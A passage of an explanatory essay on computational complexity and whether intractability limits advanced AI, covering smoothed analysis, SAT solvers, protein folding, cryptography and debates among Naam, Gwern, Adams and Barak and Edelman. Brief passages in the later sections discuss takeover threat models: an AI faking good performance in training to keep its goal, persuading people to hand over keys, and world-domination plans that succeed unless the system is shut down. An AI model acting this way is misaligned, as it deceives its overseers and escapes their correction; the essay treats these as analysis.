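| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something almost as useful | Nothing, if the answers are easy to check |
| Heuristica | Hard instances exist but are infeasible to find | Set a hard problem only after about as much work as solving it takes |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to generate, but not together with their solutions | Set problems that neither of them can solve |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible | Set problems that Gauss can't solve but the teacher can |
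| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible | Agree on a secret with the rest of the class while Gauss listens |

In Heuristica, a hypothetical world where NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average, NP-hardness would be no obstacle in practice. Most cryptographers believe we live in Cryptomania, where public-key cryptography is possible and some distributions of instances are therefore hard. But nobody has ruled out even Algorithmica, where P = NP.

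Even in Cryptomania, the instances a particular agent meets could be easy, so we have to ask which distribution they come from. Random formulas are a poor model of chip designs. In *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, Bach and Huiberts (2025) make the same objection to random linear programs, which they say lack the recognizable structure of real ones.

### Adding a little noise

The simplex method for linear programming has long been the standard example of the gap between theory and practice. It moves from corner to corner of the region the constraints allow until it reaches the best corner. In practice, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the dimensions of the problem. But for almost every major rule for choosing the next corner, researchers have built instances that take exponentially many steps.

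*Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (Spielman and Teng, 2001) introduced a way to explain why some algorithms run fast in practice despite a slow worst case. An opponent chooses an instance, and we then add a small random error to each number in its constraints. The smoothed running time is the average over these errors for the opponent's worst choice of instance. As the errors grow from tiny to very large, this measure moves from near the worst case to an ordinary average over random instances.

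For d variables, n constraints and errors of typical size σ, Spielman and Teng's bound was about n^86 × d^55 / σ^30 steps. This is polynomial, but far too large to explain why the method is fast. Bach and Huiberts have reduced the main term to about d^(11/4) × (log n)^(7/4) / √σ. If the errors become a hundred times smaller, the old bound grows by a factor of 10^60 and the new one by a factor of 10. Bach and Huiberts also show that no version of the simplex method can depend much less on σ. (Their bound is for a version designed for the proof, not the ones in commercial software.)

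These theorems suggest that the bad instances depend on coincidences in the data that measurement errors would destroy. But many numbers in a real problem are exact, such as the zeros for products that don't use a certain material. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) therefore models the software as well as its input. It proves that the simplex method takes polynomial time under assumptions based on real implementations, which, for example, accept solutions that violate a constraint very slightly.

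Other algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time even in the worst case, so these results explain why one method works well, not why a hard problem is tractable. Researchers have also applied smoothed analysis to policy iteration, a method for solving MDPs, and to simple heuristics for the travelling salesman problem. For satisfiability, it's less clear what a small error would be, because a clause either contains a variable or doesn't.

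### Hidden structure

Most people who work on SAT solvers think that the solvers exploit some structure in industrial formulas. Low treewidth makes formulas tractable, for much the same reason that it makes inference in Bayesian networks tractable, but it doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Many industrial formulas have high treewidth and are still easy to solve, according to *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021).

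Another candidate is community structure, in which variables form clusters with many clauses inside them and few between them. Industrial formulas tend to have this structure, and it correlates with solving time. However, *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proves that satisfiability remains NP-hard for formulas with good community structure. Some researchers have looked for small backdoors, which are sets of variables that make the rest of the formula easy to solve once their values are fixed. Singh and colleagues report that industrial formulas often have only large backdoors, and that backdoor size correlates weakly with solving time.

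Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, tested several of these ideas on 766 hardware designs. For each design they generated up to 100 formulas, which ask whether the circuit can first go wrong after one step, two steps, and so on. They then measured how solving time grew with the size of the formula, for a CDCL solver and for an older kind that doesn't learn clauses:

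| Growth of solving time | Designs, with learning | Designs, without learning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 333 | 169 |
| Polynomial, faster than linear | 268 | 272 |
| Exponential | 148 | 236 |
| Unclear | 17 | 89 |

Even among formulas from the same industrial source, the CDCL solver's running time grew exponentially for about a fifth of the designs. These classifications come from fitting curves to a limited range of sizes, so they aren't proofs. The number of clauses per variable, treewidth and community structure didn't distinguish the linear designs from the exponential ones. Treewidth was low for all the designs, so a method that exploits it should in principle take linear time on every one, but the CDCL solver didn't.

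Singh and colleagues propose a different measure, called a proofdoor. Suppose we split the formula for a circuit into one chunk per step. After each chunk, we keep only a summary of the information relevant to later chunks, such as which states the circuit could be in. If every summary is short and follows easily from the one before, and every chunk is simple enough, then the whole formula has a short proof that it has no solution. This resembles summing out one fact at a time in a Bayesian network, except that a summary of thirty facts might be a single clause instead of a table with a billion entries.

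Zhang and colleagues computed the most precise possible summaries for 60 of the linear designs and 28 of the exponential ones. The solver had in effect learned every summary in order as it went through the steps on 41 of the 60 linear designs. It did so on only 3 of the 28 exponential designs, but the test ran out of time on 24. The summaries also grew exponentially on most exponential designs. This is the best match so far between a structural measure and solver behaviour, but the evidence about the exponential designs is thin. Zhang and colleagues didn't study the polynomial designs, and they acknowledge that an exponential design might have short summaries they didn't find.

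The order in which a formula lists its clauses also affects solving time. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled formulas from the linear designs, which hardly changes the logical problem, solving time rose by 738% on average. Some of the structure that solvers exploit therefore comes from how engineers write the problem down.

A complete explanation may not be possible. Singh and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every family of formulas, whether the family has polynomial-size proofs.

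### Instances from nature

Whether worst-case theorems matter to an agent depends largely on where its instances come from. Engineers usually design circuits so that they can understand one part at a time, which probably makes the circuits easier for solvers too. Natural selection can also make instances easier, though not by design, as it has in protein folding.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In a simplified model, each amino acid is a bead that either avoids water or doesn't, and the chain has to lie on a grid without crossing itself. The best fold is the one with the most contacts between water-avoiding beads that aren't next to each other in the chain. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding the best fold on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard, yet many real proteins fold within milliseconds or seconds.

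Protein folding doesn't show that cells solve an NP-hard problem. Like the soap film between glass plates, a folding chain moves towards lower energy and can get stuck. A protein that got stuck in a different shape each time would usually be useless or harmful, so natural selection has left mostly proteins that fold reliably, sometimes with help from other proteins. Even these needn't reach the lowest possible energy. For example, the clumps of misfolded protein found in Alzheimer's disease may be more stable than the protein's normal form.

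In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures with almost the accuracy of laboratory measurements. The theorem is about minimizing energy for every possible chain, including ones that no organism has ever made, whereas AlphaFold only has to do well on proteins that resemble natural ones. It learned from well over 100,000 known structures and also uses related proteins from other species as clues. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close together. AlphaFold can be wrong, and it doesn't prove that any shape has the lowest energy.

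AlphaFold therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, but the theorem was a poor predictor of how well a program like AlphaFold would do. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who cited some cases of protein folding as exponentially hard problems in arguing that machine intelligence would not take off suddenly.

Hard instances also occur in nature. In a spin glass, some pairs of atoms have lower energy when their magnetic directions match and others when they differ, and no arrangement gives every pair its lower energy. Francisco Barahona proved in 1982 that finding the lowest-energy arrangement is NP-hard for three-dimensional models of such materials. Real spin glasses don't reach that arrangement. Their properties keep drifting slowly for as long as anyone measures them, and no process has selected these materials for settling quickly.

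### Problems an agent can avoid

An agent with a goal often has several ways to reach it, and it needs only one that is easy to plan. Suppose it can think of ten plans, each with an independent 20% chance of being easy to evaluate. The chance that at least one is easy is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The agent can still act, though it may miss a better plan that was too hard to evaluate.

An agent can also change the problem, for example by adding sensors or splitting a task into separate parts. *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions warehouse owners who put lines or barcodes on the floor so that their robots can always locate themselves.

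Avoiding hard instances works less well when the goal specifies the instance. A chemist who needs a drug against a particular virus can't choose an easier virus, and a mathematician trying to settle a particular conjecture can't replace it with a simpler one.

### Instances from an opponent

Rare bad cases become important when an attacker can choose them. *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions Quicksort, a common sorting method. It usually takes about n × log₂ n steps to sort n items, but some input orders take about n². For a million items, that is about 20 million steps versus a trillion. The bad orders may almost never occur without an attacker, but an attacker who knows how a website's server uses Quicksort can send it one repeatedly until the site stops responding. Programmers can often prevent this by having Quicksort make random choices that the attacker can't predict.

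Cryptographers build hard instances on purpose, like the building with the two doors, whose rule depended on a 128-bit key. Even a machine that tries 10^18 keys a second would need about 10^13 years to try all 2^128 keys, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. On average, it would find the right key in half that time. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work but adds almost none for the legitimate user. Grover's algorithm would reduce the search to about 2^64 steps on a quantum computer, but a 256-bit key would raise it to 2^128 again.

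This calculation assumes that the attacker has no better method than trying keys, which nobody has proved for any practical cipher. Basing a cipher on an NP-hard problem doesn't guarantee security either. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on a version of the suitcase problem. Their method produced only instances with a hidden structure, and in 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast way to solve them. Worst-case hardness isn't enough for a cipher, which needs instances that are hard almost every time, as in Minicrypt or Cryptomania.

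Opponents can build hard instances outside cryptography too. Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and colleagues showed in 2010 that a seller could spread bad loans among many financial products in a pattern that lowers the products' value and that buyers probably can't detect with any feasible computation. Buyers who suspect this can refuse to buy.

Attackers who face a strong cipher also look for easier problems than searching through 2^128 keys. *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes how, according to documents that Edward Snowden leaked, the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post to plant bugs in them, tapped cables between data centres, stole keys and exploited faults in software.

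## Do these results limit what advanced AI could do?

Several writers have argued that intractability will keep AI systems from becoming far more capable than people, or at least from doing so suddenly. Others reply that the theorems have almost no practical bearing on the question. The two sides mostly agree about the mathematics but disagree about how often an AI system would have to solve hard instances and how much it would gain by solving slightly larger ones than its rivals can.

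### If intelligence gets harder to improve

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In his 2014 essay *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam argues that growing difficulty would prevent this. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and a human team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team, Naam calculates that this AI can build one 40% more intelligent than itself. The next gain is 19%, and later gains are smaller still. If the team is at level 1, the AIs are at levels 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, never reaching 4, which is twice the first AI's level.

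This ceiling depends on every designer having the same time and hardware, as the writer Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. An AI at level 4 could reach level 8 by working four times as long or using four times as many computers. The calculation also assumes that each AI starts from scratch, although an AI could match its own level with almost no effort by copying itself. If each AI improves on its predecessor's design and does only the extra work, the levels become 2, 3.46, 5.08, 6.80 and so on. The gains approach 2 per generation and never stop. Naam's main conclusion still holds because this growth is steady rather than explosive, but there is no longer a ceiling.

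Growth could also speed up if each improvement helps enough with the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reviews economic models in which AI systems do the research that makes AI more efficient. With a fixed stock of hardware, the efficiency A grows at a rate proportional to

A^(1 + λ − β).

Here β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ, which is at most 1, measures how much a larger research effort adds. If λ is 0.6, a β of 0.4 gives an exponent of 1.2 and faster-than-exponential growth, while a β of 0.9 gives an exponent of 0.7 and slower-than-exponential growth. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above 0, so diminishing returns to ideas are compatible with either outcome. Nothing in complexity theory determines λ or β for AI research.

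*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also identifies a delay that this formula leaves out. Each round of improvement takes time, since somebody has to train a new model or build new chips. Capability can grow without limit before some fixed date only if the length of each round shrinks toward zero fast enough. But growth can be faster than exponential even if every round takes equally long.

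Another difficulty for Naam is that intelligence has no agreed numerical scale. In chess, for example, Gwern gives 2,882 as Magnus Carlsen's peak rating and 3,358 as the rating of a leading program in 2016. The program's rating is 17% higher, but ratings are logarithms of odds, and this gap gives the program odds of about 15 to 1 against Carlsen. The program could be called 17% better or 15 times better, depending on the scale. "Difficulty grows with the square of intelligence" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale, because on a different scale the same facts could give a straight line or an exponential.

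Naam also points to Intel, which has long used processors to design better ones without setting off an intelligence explosion. He says each doubling took roughly the same time. But constant doubling times mean exponential growth, which would have hit the ceiling in his own model long ago. Intel didn't work with fixed resources, though, and chip progress has needed ever more labour and capital. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, compared the question to estimating how many alien civilizations exist, which depends on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely enough.

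### Everyday tasks and formal hardness

Richardson's *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* (2025) argues more modestly that even a superhuman system would struggle to pack a suitcase, schedule a meeting or plan a round of errands optimally, because these problems are NP-hard in general. Language models give better answers when they think for longer, but each further gain of the same size takes several times as much computation as the last, so a user's budget limits how much the answers can improve.

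The everyday examples are weaker than they look because most of them are small. Richardson mentions eight errands around town, which can be done in 40,320 different orders. A phone can check all of them in a fraction of a second. Fifteen errands have over a trillion orders, but a standard method that stores the best route through each set of stops needs only about 7 million steps. One commenter objected that people pack by making quick decisions about what to leave behind, without solving an optimization problem. Richardson replied that these tasks mix hard computation with subjective judgement. Elsewhere in the discussion, Richardson mostly agreed with Gwern and called complexity a "soft limit".

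Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013, puts more weight on the theorems. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) objects to arguments that treat a superintelligence as almost godlike and then call for extreme measures to prevent it. He argues that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" because it has no technical definition, whereas hardness is technically defined and applies to every computer, however clever its program. He suggests building barriers around AI systems out of hard problems, as cryptographers do against eavesdroppers. Even without such barriers, he expects naturally occurring hard problems to limit AI systems, just as they limit us.

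Adams is right that hardness has an exact meaning, but it's a property of infinite families of instances, while worries about AI concern particular acts. His three examples of hard problems are the travelling salesman problem, satisfiability and the suitcase problem, and existing programs often solve large instances of all three. To show that intractability would stop an AI system from taking over a company, say, one would have to prove that the takeover requires solving hard instances of some problem. Adams doesn't attempt this for any such act, and he admits that he has no exact translation from cryptography to AI safety. A cipher keeps an AI system without the key from reading a file, but not from persuading someone to hand over the key.

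The missing definition of intelligence doesn't set a limit either. People won wars and built companies long before anyone could define the abilities involved.

### Forecasts that stop improving

Extra computation can also be useless because the agent lacks information. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accepted that AI systems would come to outperform people at work that others can judge on its own merits, such as designing a bridge or writing software. They expected a much smaller advantage in setting long-term strategy for a company or a country. Such strategies depend on many people who are hard to predict, and small unknown differences can grow into large ones.

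Their analogy is weather forecasting. If forecast errors double every two days, a forecaster with measurements a thousand times more precise can predict only about 20 days further ahead with the same accuracy. Measurements a million times more precise add about 40 days. Far enough ahead, a sophisticated model does no better than the seasonal average.

Even an agent with unlimited computation would be limited by the information in its observations. An agent with enough computing power could find the best policy for any POMDP with a fixed horizon, but that policy may be hardly better than a rule of thumb if the observations contain little information about what matters.

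As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Those who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 above, although they earned three times as much as the doctors. This is some evidence that running a large company depends less on what the tests measure. But the chief executives' scores rise with company size, from about 0.4 at the smallest firms to 0.6 at mid-sized ones and 0.85 at the largest. And we can infer little from differences among people about a system far outside the human range.

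Barak and Edelman also argue that the relevant contest is between AI systems that pursue long-term goals and people who have powerful AI tools for short-term tasks, rather than unaided people. If both sides have equally good engineers and hackers, the AI side needs better long-range strategy to win, and Barak and Edelman expect its advantage to be smallest there. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of the essay replied that this argument neglects dangers that don't rely on superior long-range planning. For example, a system might acquire a long-term goal during training and perform well to keep training from changing it.

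### What the argument has to assume

In Gwern's reconstruction, the argument for a limit is that most tasks an intelligent agent faces are in hard complexity classes, so it can solve only small instances. The best agent would therefore solve only slightly larger instances than the others, get only slightly greater rewards, and have only a slightly greater effect on the world in the long run. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers every premise doubtful or false. The LessWrong forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical implications for what AI systems or people can do.

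The argument depends on the premise that the instances that matter are about as hard as the worst ones. No theorem implies this, and plenty of practical experience suggests otherwise. The chip designs and the Korean bars are two examples, and Gwern quotes a third from a 2012 paper by Rintanen, whose planner translated an airport planning task into a formula with 1.46 million variables and over 141 million clauses, and solved it. The same is true of the halting problem, since the LessWrong poster can tell at a glance whether many important programs will halt. The premise is much safer when an opponent chooses the instance or the goal itself determines it.

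An agent may also be able to use approximate answers where exact ones are intractable. Gwern mentions a traveling-salesman tour of 1,904,711 cities that researchers had shown by 2007 to be within 0.05% of the shortest possible. But guaranteeing even a rough approximation is intractable in general for POMDPs and for conditional probabilities.

I think the better reply is that an agent competing with others doesn't need a guarantee.

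An advanced AI only needs heuristics that work better than its rivals', even if they are imperfect. Gwern quotes Aaronson's point that robots wouldn't have to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time to take over the world.

Applying these theorems to advanced AI also requires an assumption about resources, because they describe how much computation a problem takes, not how much an agent can acquire. Naam observes that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, yet chemistry is still hard to simulate. The fastest approximate methods take time proportional to the square of the system's size, so a trillionfold increase in computing power lets them handle systems a million times larger. For a method that takes 2^n steps for a system of size n, the same increase adds only about 40 to n. How much extra hardware helps therefore depends on which method is accurate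 enough for the purpose, and Naam warns that the fastest methods are also the least accurate.

The last steps in the argument concern the value of small advantages, which complexity theory doesn't measure. The chess program with odds of 15 to 1 would win about 94% of its games against Carlsen, ignoring draws, but about 99.8% of five-game matches. An investor who earns 6% a year instead of 5% has about 60% more money after fifty years. On other tasks, even a large advantage is worth nothing. A codebreaker who can try a thousand times more keys than anyone else still won't find a 128-bit key.

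Gwern also uses animal brains to argue that extra brainpower can have enormous consequences despite diminishing returns. A human has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, and each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet humans have remade the planet. But Barak and Edelman point out that the world economy grew about 10,000-fold after the scientific revolution, while our brains stayed much the same as those of our hunter-gatherer ancestors. They give most of the credit for that growth to our ability to pass on knowledge. Both views can be true, since a species may need a certain kind of brain before it can accumulate knowledge.

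### Changing the problem

An agent in an unpredictable world can sometimes make its own part of that world more predictable, which partly answers Barak and Edelman. Gwern quotes a remark that Dyson attributed to John von Neumann, that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones. For example, a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather. Similarly, a company that can't tell which supplier will fail can order from three. If each fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time.

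Adding sensors, as in the warehouse, changes what an agent needs to work out. But unless P = NP, no fast method can turn every instance of an NP-hard problem into an easy problem whose answer settles the original. Using such a method and then solving the easy problem would be a fast algorithm for the NP-hard one. So an agent that changes the problem has to give something up, such as the exact goal or the certainty that its method will always work, or act on the world so that it faces a different instance.

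Some goals, such as settling one particular conjecture, can't be met by controlling a process or by solving a substitute problem. Control also requires power over the process. Nobody has that power over the weather, and other people may refuse to give it. A substitute can leave out something important, as when a fast approximation in chemistry gives the wrong answer about a drug.

In a more extreme example, from the discussion under *10 quick takes about AGI*, the poster expected some ciphers to resist even a superintelligence, but asked why that would matter if the AI could take the computer and its owner apart atom by atom. A commenter doubted that such technology is feasible. The poster conceded that developing it might also involve an intractable problem, but took human success at designing engines and processors as weak evidence that it wouldn't.

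The same commenter argued that a plan for world domination depends on the reactions of many different people, and that a single suspicious person could ruin it. If a plan needs twenty people to react as expected, and each does so 95% of the time, the plan works only 36% of the time. Another participant answered that a system can usually make several attempts and learn from each. Repeated attempts help only if a failure doesn't get the system shut down.

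### Is complexity still evidence?

Some readers who accept most of Gwern's essay think ignoring complexity classes altogether would be a mistake. Learning that sorting a list takes about n log n steps is good evidence that sorting is easy, just as learning that no known classical method can simulate quantum systems in polynomial time is good evidence that simulating them is hard. One reader wrote that a problem's complexity class is almost no evidence about whether an AI could solve it, but later withdrew the claim. Another suggested that the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer is a better guide than the worst-case difficulty of finding an exact one.

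This view seems about right. Planning tests on language models fit it fairly well, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better in Blocksworld, where finding some valid plan is easy, than in Sokoban, which is PSPACE-complete. But evidence from a closer look at the actual instances can easily outweigh a problem's complexity class, as happened with protein folding.

### Four claims about limits

People who cite intractability as a limit on AI may have any of four claims in mind:

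| Claim | Support from the theorems |
|---|---|
| No feasible agent makes the best choice in every situation | Strong |
| Some tasks are beyond every feasible agent | Strong for whole families of problems, but a particular task needs further assumptions |
| Returns to computation diminish | Partial, because it depends on the task and on how one measures the return |
| AI can't far exceed human ability | None |

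Hardly anyone in this debate thinks a feasible agent could be optimal everywhere. Gwern concludes that complexity classes show at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent.

Breaking a well-designed cipher without the key is the best candidate for a specific task that no agent could do, though the security of any one cipher is unproven. The LessWrong poster also expects that no agent could do this, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in *10 quick takes about AGI* that complexity theory has no practical implications.

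Diminishing returns are harder to assess. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* models the chance of success at a task as an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of computation. If each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the odds of success by ten, an agent that starts with a 1% chance of success goes to 9%, 50%, 91% and 99% with successive increases. Each extra processor adds less than the one before it, but the second and third tenfold increases each add 41 percentage points, which may be enough to make a useless system reliable.

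These theorems don't support the claim that AI can't far exceed human ability, because they limit people too. Gwern quotes Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, who argued that some mathematical problems will always be too hard for computers, so people who study them will always have work. But a problem too hard for every computer is also too hard for mathematicians, unless brains can do something that computers can't.

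Two agents under the same limits can still differ greatly in ability. Chess programs face the same game tree as people, and in 2020 one beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura despite starting two pawns down, according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*. The same essay shows a blocked position that people can easily see is a draw but that Stockfish evaluates as winning for White. So a program can be far better than any human at chess without being better in every position.

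It is also no comfort that a person with enough time and paper could carry out any computation that an AI can. Gwern compares this to an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years, which might in principle work out what humans are doing. No such ant exists, and even if one did, the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant. An AI system also does not have to solve harder problems than people do to have a large effect. A program with human abilities could run as a million copies, and no complexity theorem limits what those copies could accomplish on problems that each of them can already solve.

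### A planner that is never wrong

One recent theorem does appear to separate people from machines. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, define three properties that an AI system might have:

- It is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is *trusted* if some group of people assume that it is accurate.
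- It has *human-level reasoning* if it has at least some chance of solving every instance for which a person has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three. In the case of planning, the proof uses a puzzle about a computer program D. Each state of the puzzle is a state of D's memory, the only move is to run D's next step, and the goal is to reach a state in which D has stopped. A plan therefore exists exactly when D eventually stops. D itself works like this:

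1. It gives this very puzzle to the planner.
2. If the planner answers "no plan exists", D stops.
3. If the planner answers anything else, D runs forever.

If the planner answered "no plan exists", D would stop, so a plan would exist and the planner would be wrong. If the planner claimed to have a plan, D would run forever, so it would also be wrong. A planner that is never wrong must therefore answer "don't know". D then runs forever, so no plan exists. Anyone who assumes that the planner is accurate can work this out, but the planner can't answer "no plan exists" without making that answer false.

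The puzzle has infinitely many possible states, but Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a finite version, about whether D stops within T steps. The planner has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps, while the person's proof stays equally short however large T is. If T = 10^30, no feasible planner could run that long. Other versions cover puzzles that do have a solution and the task of checking whether a program ever does something harmful. Giving probabilities instead of definite answers doesn't avoid the problem. If a system always finishes and its stated probabilities are always within 25 percentage points of the truth, it always declines to judge some program that provably halts at least 99% of the time.

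Being human has little to do with it, though. Suppose a lamp goes on exactly when Alice says it will stay off. If Alice never says anything false, she can't predict what the lamp will do, because either prediction would make itself wrong. Bob, who trusts her, can safely say it will stay off because the lamp doesn't depend on what he says, not because he is cleverer than Alice. A second AI system that assumed the planner was accurate could solve the puzzle about D in the same way. Panigrahy and Sharan say they don't aim to show that human reasoning is strictly superior, but they point out that retraining the planner to handle D only leads to a new puzzle about the retrained planner.

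The definitions are also very strict. A system that gave one wrong answer in a trillion wouldn't count as accurate, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it. People don't meet that standard either. A system that solved every problem anyone cared about, but not the puzzle about D, wouldn't count as having human-level reasoning. "Trusted" means only that people assume the system is accurate. If they are mistaken, their proof about D may lead them to a false conclusion.

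Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that this is a worst-case result and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. They suggest that self-reference may not be far-fetched once AI systems have general abilities. For example, a company might ask an AI system to check software that calls the same system. The company could avoid the self-reference in this case by using a different system to check the software.
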